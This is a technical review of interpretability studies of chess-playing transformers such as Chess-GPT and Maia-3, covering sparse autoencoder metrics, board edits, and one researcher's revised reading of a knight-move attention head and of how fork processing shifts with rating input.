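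reconstruction = (1/N) Σ_x F1(predicted properties of board x, true properties of board x).

In an invented example, White has a knight on f3 in 100 of 1,000 positions. Feature A is on in 120 positions, 66 of which have the knight, so its F1 is 132/220 = 0.60. Feature B detects the knight together with a pawn on e4, and feature C detects it together with a castled king. Each is on in a separate set of 40 positions and is always right, for an F1 of 80/140 = 0.57. Coverage for this property is 0.60, the best single score. Reconstruction leaves out A, because it is right only 55% of the time, and uses B and C, which together find 80 of the 100 knights with no false positives. The score for a board combines many such predictions. If a board has 20 pieces and the reliable features predict 16 pieces, 15 of them correctly, its F1 is 30/36 = 0.83.

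Chess-GPT's dictionaries contain many features like B and C, for configurations such as a white pawn on e4 with a knight on f3. This explains why the best reconstruction score for piece locations is 0.85 while the best coverage is only 0.48. (A breakdown by property gives 0.67 and 0.41 for what should be the same quantities, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Linear probes score 0.98. Dictionaries trained on a network with random weights reach 0.01 for reconstruction and 0.11 for coverage.

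The researchers left out pieces on their starting squares when they scored reconstruction. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a network can predict most of the board just from how far along the text is. A dictionary trained on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

### Forks and pins score badly

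For properties closer to tactics, the results are much weaker:

| Property | Linear probe | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player to move can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
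| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The perfect score for being in check does not require understanding the board. Game records mark a check with a plus sign, so the model can get the answer from the text of the previous move.

The coverage of 0.54 for being able to give check is hardly better, because dictionaries from a random network reach 0.52. Even a feature that is always on gets a higher F1 when the property is more common. It scores 2p/(1 + p) for a property that holds in a fraction p of positions, or 0.52 if a check is available in about 35% of them. The linear probe scores 0.93, so the network has the information, but the dictionaries have failed to isolate it in a single feature.

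For forks, coverage of 0.38 against 0.07 for random weights is a real gain, but even the linear probe reaches only 0.68, so it isn't clear that there was a clean fork direction for a dictionary to find. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that Chess-GPT doesn't represent forks linearly, and leave open whether it represents them at all. They tested only the sixth layer, so it might also represent them at another. For pins, coverage is 0.33 against 0.25 for random weights, which is little evidence that any one feature is a general pin detector, although one of the features they hand-picked as examples responds to moves that block a diagonal check and leave the blocking piece pinned.

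The researchers built the metrics mainly to compare ways of training autoencoders. A common penalty on feature activity, λ Σ fᵢ, also shrinks the activations needed for accurate reconstruction. Their alternative, p-annealing, changes the penalty to λ Σ fᵢᵖ and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training, so the penalty depends increasingly on how many features are active rather than how strongly. On their coverage metric, p-annealing did about as well as a gated autoencoder, which needs 50% more computation.

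Researchers had been judging dictionaries by the average number of active features and by how well the model still predicts when the reconstructed activation replaces the original. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on those measures, but the larger ones scored better on the new metrics, coverage and board reconstruction. These results are from 2024, and the same answer key can be used to grade autoencoders trained with newer methods.

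### Editing the board with a dictionary

Coverage and reconstruction test only whether features match the board. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested whether a dictionary helps change what the model does. They used a different chess GPT, with 12 layers, trained on 94 million Lichess games. Its tokens are square names instead of single characters.

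As in Karvonen's pawn deletion, the researchers delete the piece that the model most wants to move from its internal board. They then measure how much probability the model gives to continuations that are legal without that piece. They compared three ways to choose the direction of the shift:

- the weights of a linear probe trained on the residual stream
- the weights of a probe trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder, translated back into the residual stream
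- the difference between the autoencoder's average features with and without the piece, translated back in the same way

Edits with the ordinary linear probe put 88.8% of the probability on legal continuations. With no edit, 41.0% is already on legal continuations, because the model usually gives some weight to moves by other pieces. The autoencoder edits, for which the abstract gives 41%, therefore did almost nothing. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement over no edit is too small to matter, but the abstract calls both the probe and autoencoder figures success rates, which makes the autoencoder edits sound nearly half as effective as the probe edits.

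The successful edits are specific. The linear probe's shift left the model's top choice unchanged only 0.05% of the time, compared with 98.75% for a random shift of the same size. In one example, after 1.e4 d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. The researchers then edited four squares at once, returning Black's d-pawn to d7 and advancing Black's e-pawn to e5, where it blocks White's pawn. After the edit, the model gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2 and almost none to moving the blocked pawn.

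Edits worked best at layers 3 to 7, while probes read the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8. Karvonen had found a similar pattern in the 8-layer Chess-GPT, where editing only the fifth layer succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the last. Davis and colleagues suggest that the model has already used the board by the later layers, so changing it there has less effect.

They blame the autoencoders' failure on the training objective, which rewards features that help reconstruction whether or not they correspond to chess concepts. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. They didn't try the difference of averages on the raw activations, which would have shown how much of the failure comes from the dictionary. They also didn't switch off individual features, which is the more usual way to intervene with a dictionary. Their dictionaries also seem to have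 been poor, since probes trained on the features usually predicted the board state less accurately than a linear probe given only the network's input embeddings.

Yoann Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) uses a feature dictionary to study why a program prefers one line of play to another. It compares chosen and rejected lines, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, but looks for many features at once instead of one direction per idea. The autoencoder trains on pairs of activations, one from each line. Its objective encourages some features to respond to what the two lines share and others to what differs between them. Features in the second group are candidate explanations for the choice. Poupart interpreted the features mainly by looking at examples, with sanity checks for spurious correlations, so these explanations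 are still tentative.

### Maia-3's transcoder

Maia-3, unlike Chess-GPT, has separate activations for every square. Monroe and colleagues trained their transcoder on layers 3 and 4 (the fourth and fifth of eight, counting from zero). They chose these layers because they had limited computing power and these seemed easiest to interpret in a preliminary look. Their results may therefore not be typical of the other six layers.

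The transcoder is "cross-layer", meaning that features read at layer 3 help to reproduce the MLP's output at both layers, while features read at layer 4 contribute only to layer 4:

output₃ ≈ D₃₃a₃

output₄ ≈ D₃₄a₃ + D₄₄a₄,

where a₃ and a₄ are the feature activations, the D matrices translate them into outputs, and constant terms are omitted. A single feature can thus account for something that affects both layers, instead of appearing once in each.

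The researchers standardised the activations before training, so the reconstruction error of 1.6% means the features reproduce about 98% of the variation in the MLP outputs. They also report a sparsity of 0.90. If this means that 90% of the features are off at a typical square, then about 800 of the 8,192 are on, which is a lot to examine to explain one square. They don't report how well Maia-3 predicts moves with the transcoder in place, so we don't know how much the missing 2% affects its predictions.

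To show what the features look like, they annotated the first 20 from each layer. The numbering is arbitrary, which makes this close to a random sample and much more informative than a selection of favourites. Some of the labels, slightly reworded:

| Layer and feature | What the researchers think it detects |
|---|---|
| Layer 3, feature 12 | A square where the player to move can place a knight to give check |
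| Layer 3, feature 9 | An enemy knight or bishop on the edge of the board, pinned to a rook |
| Layer 4, feature 5 | An enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop |
| Layer 3, feature 15 | An enemy king in danger of checkmate on the back rank |
| Layer 3, feature 0 | A square where a pawn can advance to attack a bishop |
| Layer 3, feature 5 | Either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn |
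| Layer 4, feature 12 | Various key squares in endgames |

Among 38 of the 40 features, Monroe and colleagues mark six as not interpretable and one, the endgame feature in the table, as not fully interpretable. The other 31, or about 82%, have usable labels, though some are loose. The feature for a corner rook or a centre pawn move seems to combine two unrelated features. Features 8 and 16 of layer 3 may be duplicates, since both are labelled as roughly a square that pawns of both colours control.

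The knight-check feature is the closest to a royal fork. In the worked example, if the label is right, the feature should be active at c7, where the knight would fork king and queen, and also at f6, where the knight would give check but Black's g-pawn could take it. The feature therefore covers only the check, and something else has to register the attack on the queen. The transcoder also can't show how information about the knight on d5 and the king on e8 reached c7, because it replaces only the MLP. Later work on BT4, a Leela network, uses sparse replacements for attention as well.

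Monroe and colleagues claim that the dictionary includes fork and pin features. The sample supports this for pins, with two examples, but none of the 38 labels mentions a fork. The dictionary could still contain fork features, since even if 600 of its 8,192 features were fork detectors, a random sample of 38 would include none of them about 6% of the time. But the evidence for fork features is mainly the researchers' own reading of top-activating positions elsewhere in the dictionary.

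The pin labels and the other labels have the same weakness. The researchers named the features by looking at their strongest activations in Lichess games, without checking the names against a rule or removing a feature to see the effect. For the knight-check feature, a short program could list every square where a knight can give check and compute an F1 score for each threshold, as Karvonen and colleagues did for Chess-GPT. Removing the feature at c7 would show whether the logit of Nc7+ depends on it. Without such tests it's easy to choose the wrong name, as happened with an attention head in Maia-3 that at first looked like a fork detector.

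## Maia-3: the attention head first taken for a fork detector

Working on his own in the summer of 2026, Litman studied attention head 5 in layer 5 of the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3 and published the work as three posts on the forum LessWrong. In the first two posts, the head appears to be where the model recognises a knight fork. In the third, from August, he rejects that interpretation and calls the head a "knight move auditor", which raises the scores of useful knight moves and lowers the scores of useless ones. Several controls and an ablation with a dramatic effect had been consistent with the fork label before he tried the same tactic with a different piece.

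This version of Maia-3 has eight layers with eight heads each, both numbered from zero, so layer 5 is the sixth. It correctly predicts the human's move 55.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the largest version. CSSLab, the group that built the model, provides the weights of both versions in its *Maia-3* code repository, so outsiders can rerun Litman's experiments, which they can't do with AlphaZero.

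### How the geometry of the board enters attention

Ordinary attention compares the contents of two squares, using the product q(i) · k(j). Nothing in that formula reflects the fact that c7 and e8 are a knight's move apart, so the network would have to learn to write each square's location into its vector and then work out the geometry from there. Monroe and colleagues help it along with a second term, which they call geometric attention bias, or GAB:

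e(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + B(i, j).

The sum then goes through softmax, which turns scores into attention weights. B is a 64 × 64 grid of numbers. Each head has its own, and the network recomputes it for every position. Leaving out the normalisation and nonlinear steps, the 5-million-parameter model does this as follows:

1. It averages the vectors of all 64 squares and compresses the result to 64 numbers, a rough summary of the position.
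2. From this summary it computes 64 coefficients c₁, …, c₆₄ for each head.
3. It uses the coefficients to mix 64 templates: B(i, j) = Σ cₖTₖ(i, j).

Each template Tₖ is itself a 64 × 64 grid, learned in training and then fixed. All the heads in all the layers draw on the same 64 templates and differ only in how they mix them. (The larger versions have 128 templates and a more detailed summary of the board.)

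The idea comes from Leela, whose developers describe a forerunner called smolgen in Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024). They first added a fixed bias to each head, which made their network play as if it were 50% larger. Letting the bias change with the position improved play by about as much again. They reasoned that distant squares have less to do with each other when pawns block the centre than when the board is open.

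In the royal fork from the first section, White's knight lands on c7, from which it can reach a6, a8, b5, d5, e6 and e8. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query–key scores in the row for c7 are 1.5 for the queen on a8, 1.0 for the king on e8 and 0 for every other square. Without a bias, about 6% of c7's attention goes to the queen and 4% to the king, with the rest spread evenly over the other 62 squares. If the bias adds 3 to the score of each of the six squares the knight can reach, the shares rise to 32% and 19%.

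A head like this gives c7 exactly the information the policy head needs to detect that Nc7+ attacks the king and queen. But it would collect information from the same six squares for any knight move to c7, including one that attacks nothing.

Monroe and colleagues measured how much the two terms vary in Maia-3. For a given head and square, the GAB part of the row stays similar from one position to the next (an average correlation of 0.77), while the query–key part changes a lot (0.23). Within a single position, the GAB rows of different squares are almost uncorrelated (0.005), but the query–key rows are very similar (0.82). Roughly speaking, the query–key term highlights the same important pieces for every square, and GAB picks out the squares that are geometrically relevant to each one.

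Jenner and colleagues expected smolgen to make it much harder to explain how Leela's attention patterns arise. With Maia-3, researchers can at least plot the GAB bias and the query–key term separately, and Litman did this for the heads in layer 5. The GAB bias of head 5 is close to a perfect map of knight moves. In his running example, a black knight lands on f2 and attacks a queen on d3 and a king on h1. The bias adds 3.0 and 3.4 to the scores between f2 and those two squares, while the query–key term adds only 0.6 and 1.4.

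Most heads in this kind of network follow some piece's moves, so a head that follows the knight's is no surprise, but such patterns can mislead. One head in Leela's BT4 network seems to pick out the enemy pieces that can move to a given square. On one board, though, it connects f6 with a knight on d4, which can't move there. Lc0's developers suspect a cruder rule, in which the head gives weight to any enemy knight or bishop a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away from f6 because a different knight and a bishop can reach that square. On most boards, this rule picks out the same pieces as the obvious description.

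### Where the fork's score jumps

Litman collected 500 royal knight forks from Lichess games. In each, a player had made the forking move, the knight captured nothing, and the opponent couldn't capture it immediately. He set the model's rating input to 2700, the level of a very strong player, and applied the logit lens at 18 points: to the input, after the attention and the MLP of each layer, and to the final output. For each fork, he recorded the first point at which the forking move's logit exceeded 2.5.

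About 92% of the forks first crossed that line right after the attention step of layer 5. A few crossed far earlier, some after the attention step of layer 1. In one of these, a pawn, a bishop and a rook all protected the landing square, and Litman guesses that the early layers detect such well-protected squares.

It makes sense that the jump comes at an attention step, since a fork depends on pieces on other squares. But nearly every good move in chess does too, so this isn't specific to forks.

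The threshold of 2.5 is somewhat arbitrary, as Litman acknowledges, and it favours moves with high final scores. Suppose two moves both reach 40% of their final score after layer 5, but the fork ends up at 8 and the other move at 3 (invented numbers again). The fork is then at 3.2, above the threshold, while the other move is at 1.2. Only the fork seems to snap into place, although both scores have risen by the same proportion. In his September paper, Litman instead recorded where a fork passes 75% of its own final score, which removes this problem.

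The lens's scores are also difficult to interpret. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, had to modify the lens for Leela, which normalises the residual stream after every attention and MLP step, because sending a middle layer straight to the policy head skips the remaining normalisations. Litman also takes his readings from Maia-3 after normalisation steps but describes no such modification, so a score of 2.5 may not mean quite the same thing at layer 2 as at layer 5. Sandmann and colleagues also found that Leela's middle layers often favour the correct move in a puzzle, only for the last layers to override it, so a high score at layer 5 does not establish that the model will choose that move.

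A fork that wins the queen is almost always the best move, so layer 5 might be where the model selects its best move, whether or not it is a fork. To test this, Litman took the same measurement for the model's second-ranked move in each position. Only about 18% of these moves first crossed the threshold after the attention step of layer 5, and the rest did so in various other layers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because all 500 forks are knight moves, whereas any piece can make the second-best move. The percentages could be much the same if layer 5 dealt with knight moves in general rather than forks specifically.

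### Taking the fork apart

A better control keeps the knight move and changes what it attacks. In one set of edited boards, Litman deleted the enemy queen, so that the same move still gives check but forks nothing. In another he kept the queen and moved the enemy king to a nearby square where the knight move doesn't check it. (This was fiddly to program. The new position had to be legal, the king couldn't defend the landing square, and the knight couldn't uncover a check from another piece by moving away.) With both edits, the knight move attacks neither piece. The four versions of each position give a two-by-two table, which shows how often the move first crossed the threshold right after the attention step of layer 5:

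| | Queen attacked | Queen deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **King in check** | 92% | 70% |
| **King relocated** | 32% | 6% |

The 70% figure dismayed Litman because it seemed to mean that layer 5 had little to do with forks. Then he noticed that the move was still a check after he deleted the queen, and so still a forcing move. In his running example, the knight move is checkmate whether or not there is a queen to capture.

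Litman also found that 172 of the 500 check-only moves, or 34%, were still the model's first choice. About 70% of the 500 crossed at layer 5, so more than a third of the boards must have a knight check that crosses there without being the model's choice. Layer 5 therefore can't be only where the model settles on its best move. He provisionally concluded that layer 5 most likely resolves forcing moves and that the royal fork is the sharpest instance.

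The 6% in the last cell also shows that not every knight move jumps at layer 5. A third possibility is that the layer scores knight moves by how good they are. This would produce the same ordering, because a check is usually better than a move that attacks nothing, and a check that also wins the queen is better still.

The edits also change more than they seem to. Deleting a queen changes who is winning, which affects the move a human would play, and the model predicts that move.

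Litman then asked whether the model has a separate representation of the fork or just adds up a check and an attack on the queen. He had raised the idea earlier in a discussion under *watch a chess transformer think*, a post about his visualisation app, where he suggested comparing the fork's logit with the sum of the logits for the two separate threats. That simple sum counts the ordinary merits of the knight move twice, once for each threat. In the posts he corrects for this with the fourth kind of board:

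I = fork − check-only − queen-only + neither,

where each term is the logit of the same knight move on the corresponding board. He computed I at every depth.

With invented numbers, suppose that the move scores 1.0 when it attacks neither piece, 4.0 when it only gives check and 2.5 when it only attacks the queen. The check is then worth 3.0 and the attack on the queen 1.5. If the two simply add up, the fork should score 1.0 + 3.0 + 1.5 = 5.5, and I = 5.5 − 4.0 − 2.5 + 1.0 = 0. If the fork scores 7.0 instead, I = 1.5, and the model is giving the combination something extra. (The simple sum would be 6.5, so a perfectly additive fork at 5.5 would seem to fall short.)

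Litman expected a positive interaction. A royal fork is rare and wins a queen, so he thought a network would give it its own direction. He found that the interaction was close to zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. He concluded that the fork is mostly compositional, a check plus an attack on the queen, and left open whether the late rise means anything.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Before layer 5 the fork usually hasn't crossed the threshold, so an interaction has little chance to show up in the early layers. The late layers are the informative ones, and 1.5 logits there is substantial, because it multiplies the odds of the fork against any other move by about 4.5.

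Chess also gives us reason to expect a positive interaction. In the position from the first section, two knight moves make only one of the two threats each. Both fail, and only the fork wins anything. A model that scored forks by adding two separate threats would have to overrate the threats or underrate the fork.

Some of the 1.5 could come from how Litman chose the positions, though. He included only forks that somebody had played, and a model trained to predict human moves tends to score those highly. The edited boards weren't selected this way, so the fork term may be slightly inflated compared with the other three. In September, Litman reopened the question of whether a fork is more than the sum of its parts in a paper on the 23-million-parameter model.

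### One head carries the effect

The evidence so far was observational. To find out which part of layer 5 matters, Litman removed its attention heads one at a time. The contributions of all eight heads are already mixed together when they reach the residual stream, so he used the layer's weights to calculate exactly what one head had added, subtracted that, and ran the rest of the network as usual.

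Across 100 forks, removing head 5 lowered the logit of the forking move by an average of 2.94 (later given as 2.78), with a standard deviation of 1.27. Removing any of the other seven heads changed it by no more than 0.14. Without head 5, the fork stopped being the model's first choice in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head. In a sweep of all 64 heads in the network over 300 forks, head 5 again had by far the largest effect.

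A drop of 2.78 logits is large enough to cut a fork's probability from 80% to about 20%, if the scores of the other moves stay the same.

So the network uses head 5 when it plays a knight fork, but the head may not detect forks. Litman raised this concern at the end of the second post. Every position he had studied involved a knight move, and the head's attention follows the pattern of knight moves, so removing it might do the same damage to any good knight move.

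### Knight moves that fork nothing

The third post begins with pawn forks, since a pawn can also attack a king and queen at once, one on each of the two squares diagonally in front of it. If head 5 detects royal forks, removing it should make the model worse at these too. The average change over 250 such positions was +0.10.

Litman always subtracts the original logit from the logit after ablation, so a negative number means the head was supporting the move and a positive number means it was suppressing it. The figure for knight forks is −2.78, so +0.10 is very small by comparison. When he ablated each head in turn on 300 pawn forks, none stood out as head 5 does for knight forks.

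This rules out a general fork detector. The head could still detect knight forks specifically, and to test that, Litman needed knight moves that don't fork anything. In one position, a knight move attacks the queen from a strong central square, and ablating the head lowers that move's logit by 1.13. On a similar board, ablation lowers the logit of a royal fork by 2.01. The head therefore supports at least one good knight move that isn't a fork, though a single position is weak evidence.

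He next collected what he calls hollow attacks, which are knight moves that attack something without really threatening it, because the target is defended or can simply move away. There were 400 moves for each kind of target:

| Target of the empty threat | Change in logit after ablation (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Pawn | −0.11 ± 0.03 |
| Bishop | −0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Rook | +0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Queen | +0.56 ± 0.03 |

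Head 5 lowers the scores of empty attacks on a queen and slightly raises those of empty attacks on a pawn. A head that only registered "knight attacks queen" would do the reverse, so this is good evidence that head 5 responds to more than the geometry.

The ordering from pawn to queen is harder to interpret. A queen is worth far more than a knight, so a knight's attack on a queen is normally a real threat even when another piece defends it. If such a move threatens nothing, it probably has some other flaw, such as letting the opponent take the knight. The ordering may then reflect how bad the moves are and have little to do with the value of the target. Litman's definitions are also inconsistent here, because his next experiment counts an attack on any piece worth more than the attacker as a genuine threat, which would include every knight attack on a rook or queen.

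That experiment sorts knight moves in two ways. A good move is the model's first choice. A bad move is legal but ranks outside roughly the top ten and has a probability of at most 2%. An attacking move creates a new threat that demands a response, because the target is undefended or worth more than the knight, and a quiet move creates no new attacks at all. Litman left out captures, checks, promotions and blunders. The average changes in logit after ablation were:

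| | Quiet | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | −0.30 ± 0.03 | −0.67 ± 0.04 |
| **Bad** | +0.78 ± 0.06 | +0.27 ± 0.07 |

The head supports good knight moves and suppresses bad ones, which is why it is called the "knight move auditor". Litman was most struck by the +0.78 for moves that are both bad and quiet, such as moving a knight off an important central square for no reason. He calls these moves pointless and notes that the head suppresses them almost three times as strongly as bad attacking moves. On this view, the royal fork is at the extreme end of a scale of usefulness, and the first two posts had looked only at that end.

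### How well the new label fits

The new label is clearly better than the old one because it covers the pawn forks, the empty threats and the good quiet moves, none of which a fork detector can explain. Its weakness is that it defines "good" and "bad" by the model's own final ranking, which head 5 helped to produce.

If a head added a random positive or negative amount to the score of each knight move, regardless of the position, the moves it boosted would tend to rank higher and the moves it penalized would tend to rank lower. To a researcher who sorted the moves by final rank and then removed the head, it would seem to support good moves and suppress bad ones, even though it only added noise.

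The size of this effect can be estimated roughly. If the head's contribution is independent of the rest of the score and both are roughly bell-shaped, then

gap in the head's contribution = (σ²head / σ²total) × gap in final score,

where σ²head and σ²total are the variances of the head's contribution and of the final score. Suppose that the logits of knight moves have a standard deviation of 3 and that the good and bad groups lie 5 logits apart (both numbers are guesses). The standard errors for the empty threats imply that the head's contribution to such moves has a standard deviation of about 0.5, which would give a gap of 0.14. Among the forks the standard deviation is 1.27, which would give 0.90. The gap that Litman observed between good and bad moves is about 1.0. Selection could therefore account for anything from a seventh of the difference to nearly all of it, depending on how much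 the head's effect varies among ordinary knight moves.

The difference between quiet and attacking moves, 0.37 for good moves and 0.51 for bad ones, is safer because those labels come from the board. The test with empty threats also helps, because it at least starts from what the knight attacks. To settle the rest, somebody could grade the moves with Stockfish, or rank them by the scores the model gives with head 5 removed. The second method would stop any such selection effect from favouring the auditor label.

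The emphasis on pointless moves is also doubtful. Litman's interaction formula from the second post works on this table too:

−0.67 − (−0.30) − 0.27 + 0.78 = 0.14,

with a standard error of about 0.10. That is compatible with zero. The pointless moves have the highest figure because they are bad and also quiet, and nothing suggests that the head treats the combination specially. Nor does suppression clearly outweigh support. The 0.78 for pointless moves exceeds the 0.67 for good attacks by 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07, and forks lie far beyond both. Suppression may still be what the head does most often, since most of the knight moves available in a typical position are neither good nor threatening.

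Head 5 might simply be a routing head for knight moves, as Litman suggested at the end of the second post, and this could explain the whole pattern. The head would only carry information between squares a knight's move apart, and later layers would use it to judge the move. Without the head, those layers couldn't tell good knight moves from bad ones, so the scores of good moves would fall towards some average and those of bad moves would rise towards it. Ablating the head would then produce the signs in the table even though the judging happens in later layers.

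The logit lens provides some evidence against this for forks, because their scores jump right after the attention step of layer 5, before any later component acts. At least part of what that layer's attention writes must therefore already be in a form the policy head can use. For bad moves, Litman reports only the total effect of removing the attention head. Measuring how much of that effect reaches the policy head directly would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

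He also hasn't tested which part of the head produces its effect. Its knight-shaped bias suggests that the shape matters, but he notes that a template elsewhere in the model looks just like a bishop's moves and has no relation to where bishop moves become readable. Removing only the bias from head 5, while keeping the query–key term, would show whether the shape matters.

Forks may still matter a little more to head 5 than the new label suggests. The head supports royal knight forks about four times as strongly as good attacking moves (2.78 against 0.67). Litman excluded checks from the attacking moves, so the difference could come from the check, from the fork, or from winning a queen being a much better result. The boards with the queen deleted or the king relocated could help separate these explanations, but in the posts he used them only with the logit lens and didn't remove head 5 on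 them.

Litman's announcement of chessformer_lens, the software library he wrote for this work, includes a demonstration described as localising knight forks to a single head. The description is accurate in that removing the head ruins the model's performance on knight forks, but a reader who tries only that demonstration will conclude that the head is a fork detector, a view Litman has abandoned.

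Litman worked alone on what he describes as his first interpretability experiment, and he published it as a forum post, without peer review. The code that decides which moves count as forks, threats or quiet moves would benefit most from an independent check, because all the averages depend on it. He revised it as he went, for example after realising that it might be missing discovered checks.

The choice of model and rating also limits these findings. All three posts use the 5-million-parameter version set to play like a strong human. Monroe and colleagues found that a model's size matters several times more for predicting strong players than weak ones, so the small model is least representative of the large ones at this setting. Litman later found a knight-shaped head in the 23-million-parameter version, also in layer 5, and this head becomes more important to knight forks as the rating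 input rises.

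## Maia-3 at different skill levels: where royal forks are computed

Maia-3 imitates players of every rating with a single network, so a researcher can give it the same board at a beginner's rating and at an expert's, and compare what each attention head contributes. In September 2026 Litman did this for royal forks and found that the heads that matter are deeper in the network at higher ratings, the opposite of what he had predicted a few months earlier.

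### One network at nineteen ratings

The model receives each player's rating as a vector of 128 numbers. Monroe and colleagues trained two such vectors, one standing for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, and the model mixes them for any rating k in between:

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

Maia-3 represents each player's rating as a mix of a weak vector and a strong vector. The mix is 86% weak and 14% strong at a rating of 700, and half and half at 2500. The model attaches both players' mixed vectors to all 64 squares before the first layer. Each 100-point increase in rating moves the input the same distance along a straight line.

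Maia-3 uses the same weights at every skill level, unlike the AlphaZero snapshots, whose weights differ. Only the rating input changes between the "beginner" and the "expert", so a head that seems idle at 700 may become active at 2500.

Litman used the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which has eight layers of 16 heads. He collected 500 royal forks from Lichess games for each of four forking pieces (pawn, bishop, knight and rook). In each fork, the piece captures nothing and lands on an adequately defended square. He left out queen forks, which usually end in a trade of queens, and king forks, which are very rare. He then removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the logit of the forking move changed. This took about 1.2 million ablated runs per piece.

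### The causal centre of mass

To reduce 128 numbers to one, Litman computes what he calls the causal centre of mass, which is the average layer number weighted by ablation effect. If M(l) is the sum of the absolute logit changes from removing each head in layer l, then

C = Σ l · M(l) / Σ M(l).

Take an invented network with three layers, numbered 0, 1 and 2:

| Rating | M(0) | M(1) | M(2) | Centre of mass |
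|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (0 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1)/4 = 0.75 |
| 2500 | 2 | 1 | 3 | (0 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3)/6 = 1.17 |

The centre of mass moves 0.42 layers deeper even though the effects of layers 0 and 1 are unchanged. A deeper centre can therefore mean that early layers have less effect and late layers have more, or just that late layers have more.

The measure also ignores the direction of an effect, so a head that lowers a move's logit by 1 counts as much as a head that raises it by 1. The measure covers only attention heads and leaves out anything the MLPs do.

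### Forks move deeper, and so does everything else

For all four pieces, the centre of mass rises at each of the 18 rating steps from 700 to 2500. The table gives the total rise in layers, with 95% confidence intervals, for the fork and two other moves on the same boards. The "best other move" is the most probable move that isn't the fork, and the "blunder" is the most probable move that leaves a piece free to take. Litman chose both at a rating of 1500 and followed the same moves across all ratings.

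| Forking piece | Fork | Best other move | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +0.52 ± 0.04 | +0.22 ± 0.04 | +0.21 ± 0.03 |
| Bishop | +0.55 ± 0.04 | +0.23 ± 0.04 | +0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Knight | +0.88 ± 0.03 | +0.29 ± 0.04 | +0.32 ± 0.03 |
| Rook | +0.52 ± 0.04 | +0.26 ± 0.05 | +0.22 ± 0.03 |

The figures for forks cover only the positions where the fork is the model's first choice at every rating, which leaves between 238 and 368 positions per piece. This ensures the model always plays the move Litman is measuring, but it also removes the forks that a beginner would miss. The restriction makes little difference, as the rise over all 500 knight forks is 0.85.

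The 18 rises out of 18 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the input moves smoothly along a line. Neighbouring ratings therefore give similar results, and a curve that rises overall will tend to rise at each step. The pawn's last step, +0.002 ± 0.003, is consistent with zero. Litman also shuffled the rating labels within each position 1,000 times, and no shuffle produced shifts this large. This shows that the rating affects the centre of mass, but not why. The size of the effect and its consistency across pieces are better evidence.

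Much of the shift happens at beginner ratings. Between ratings of 700 and 1000, a sixth of the range, the knight fork makes 48% of its total rise and the pawn fork 62%. From 1600 to 2500, the knight fork rises by less than 0.2 layers. The result is therefore more informative about the difference between novices and casual players than about the difference between good club players and masters.

Since blunders and even quiet moves deepen too, forks account for only part of the effect. To isolate that part, Litman subtracts the rise for the best other move on the same board and calls the rest the excess. For the royal knight fork it is 0.850 − 0.337 = 0.513. He computed the same number for puzzles from the Lichess database, with 350 puzzles for each theme:

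| Theme | Excess (layers) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Royal knight fork (his own 500) | +0.51 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Smothered mate | +0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| Discovered attack | +0.28 | 0.22 to 0.34 |
| Hanging piece | +0.24 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Fork by any piece on any targets | +0.20 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Mate in one | +0.15 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Mate in three | +0.12 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Mate in two | +0.10 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
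| Pin | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Sacrifice | +0.01 | −0.04 to 0.06 |

Litman concludes that a move's make-up predicts how far it shifts and that difficulty doesn't, because the intervals for mates in one, two and three overlap. But mate length is only a rough measure of difficulty, and Lichess's puzzle ratings would test this more directly.

He also notes that the themes near the top resemble the knight fork, since a discovered attack involves two pieces and a knight delivers the smothered mate. The hanging piece doesn't fit this account, because taking an undefended piece is about the simplest tactic in chess, yet its excess is at least as large as that of forks in general.

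The top two rows both involve knights, so some of the excess may come from knight moves, whether or not they fork anything. Similarly, the knight head in the 5-million-parameter version turned out to handle knight moves of all kinds.

### Is a knight fork more than the sum of its parts?

Litman has some data on this, because he edited the boards as in his earlier two-by-two design, so that the same move gives only the check or only attacks the queen. In a further version, the move attacks two pieces other than the king and queen. The rises between 700 and 2500 were:

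| Piece | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Two other pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | +0.53 | +0.28 | +0.18 | +0.26 |
| Knight | +0.86 | +0.40 | +0.34 | +0.56 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.27 |

Knight moves shift more than bishop or rook moves in every column, so the type of piece matters. But knight moves that attack two lesser pieces also shift more than those that attack only the queen (0.56 against 0.34), while for rooks the two shifts are about equal. This is the best sign in the study that having two targets matters when the attacker is a knight.

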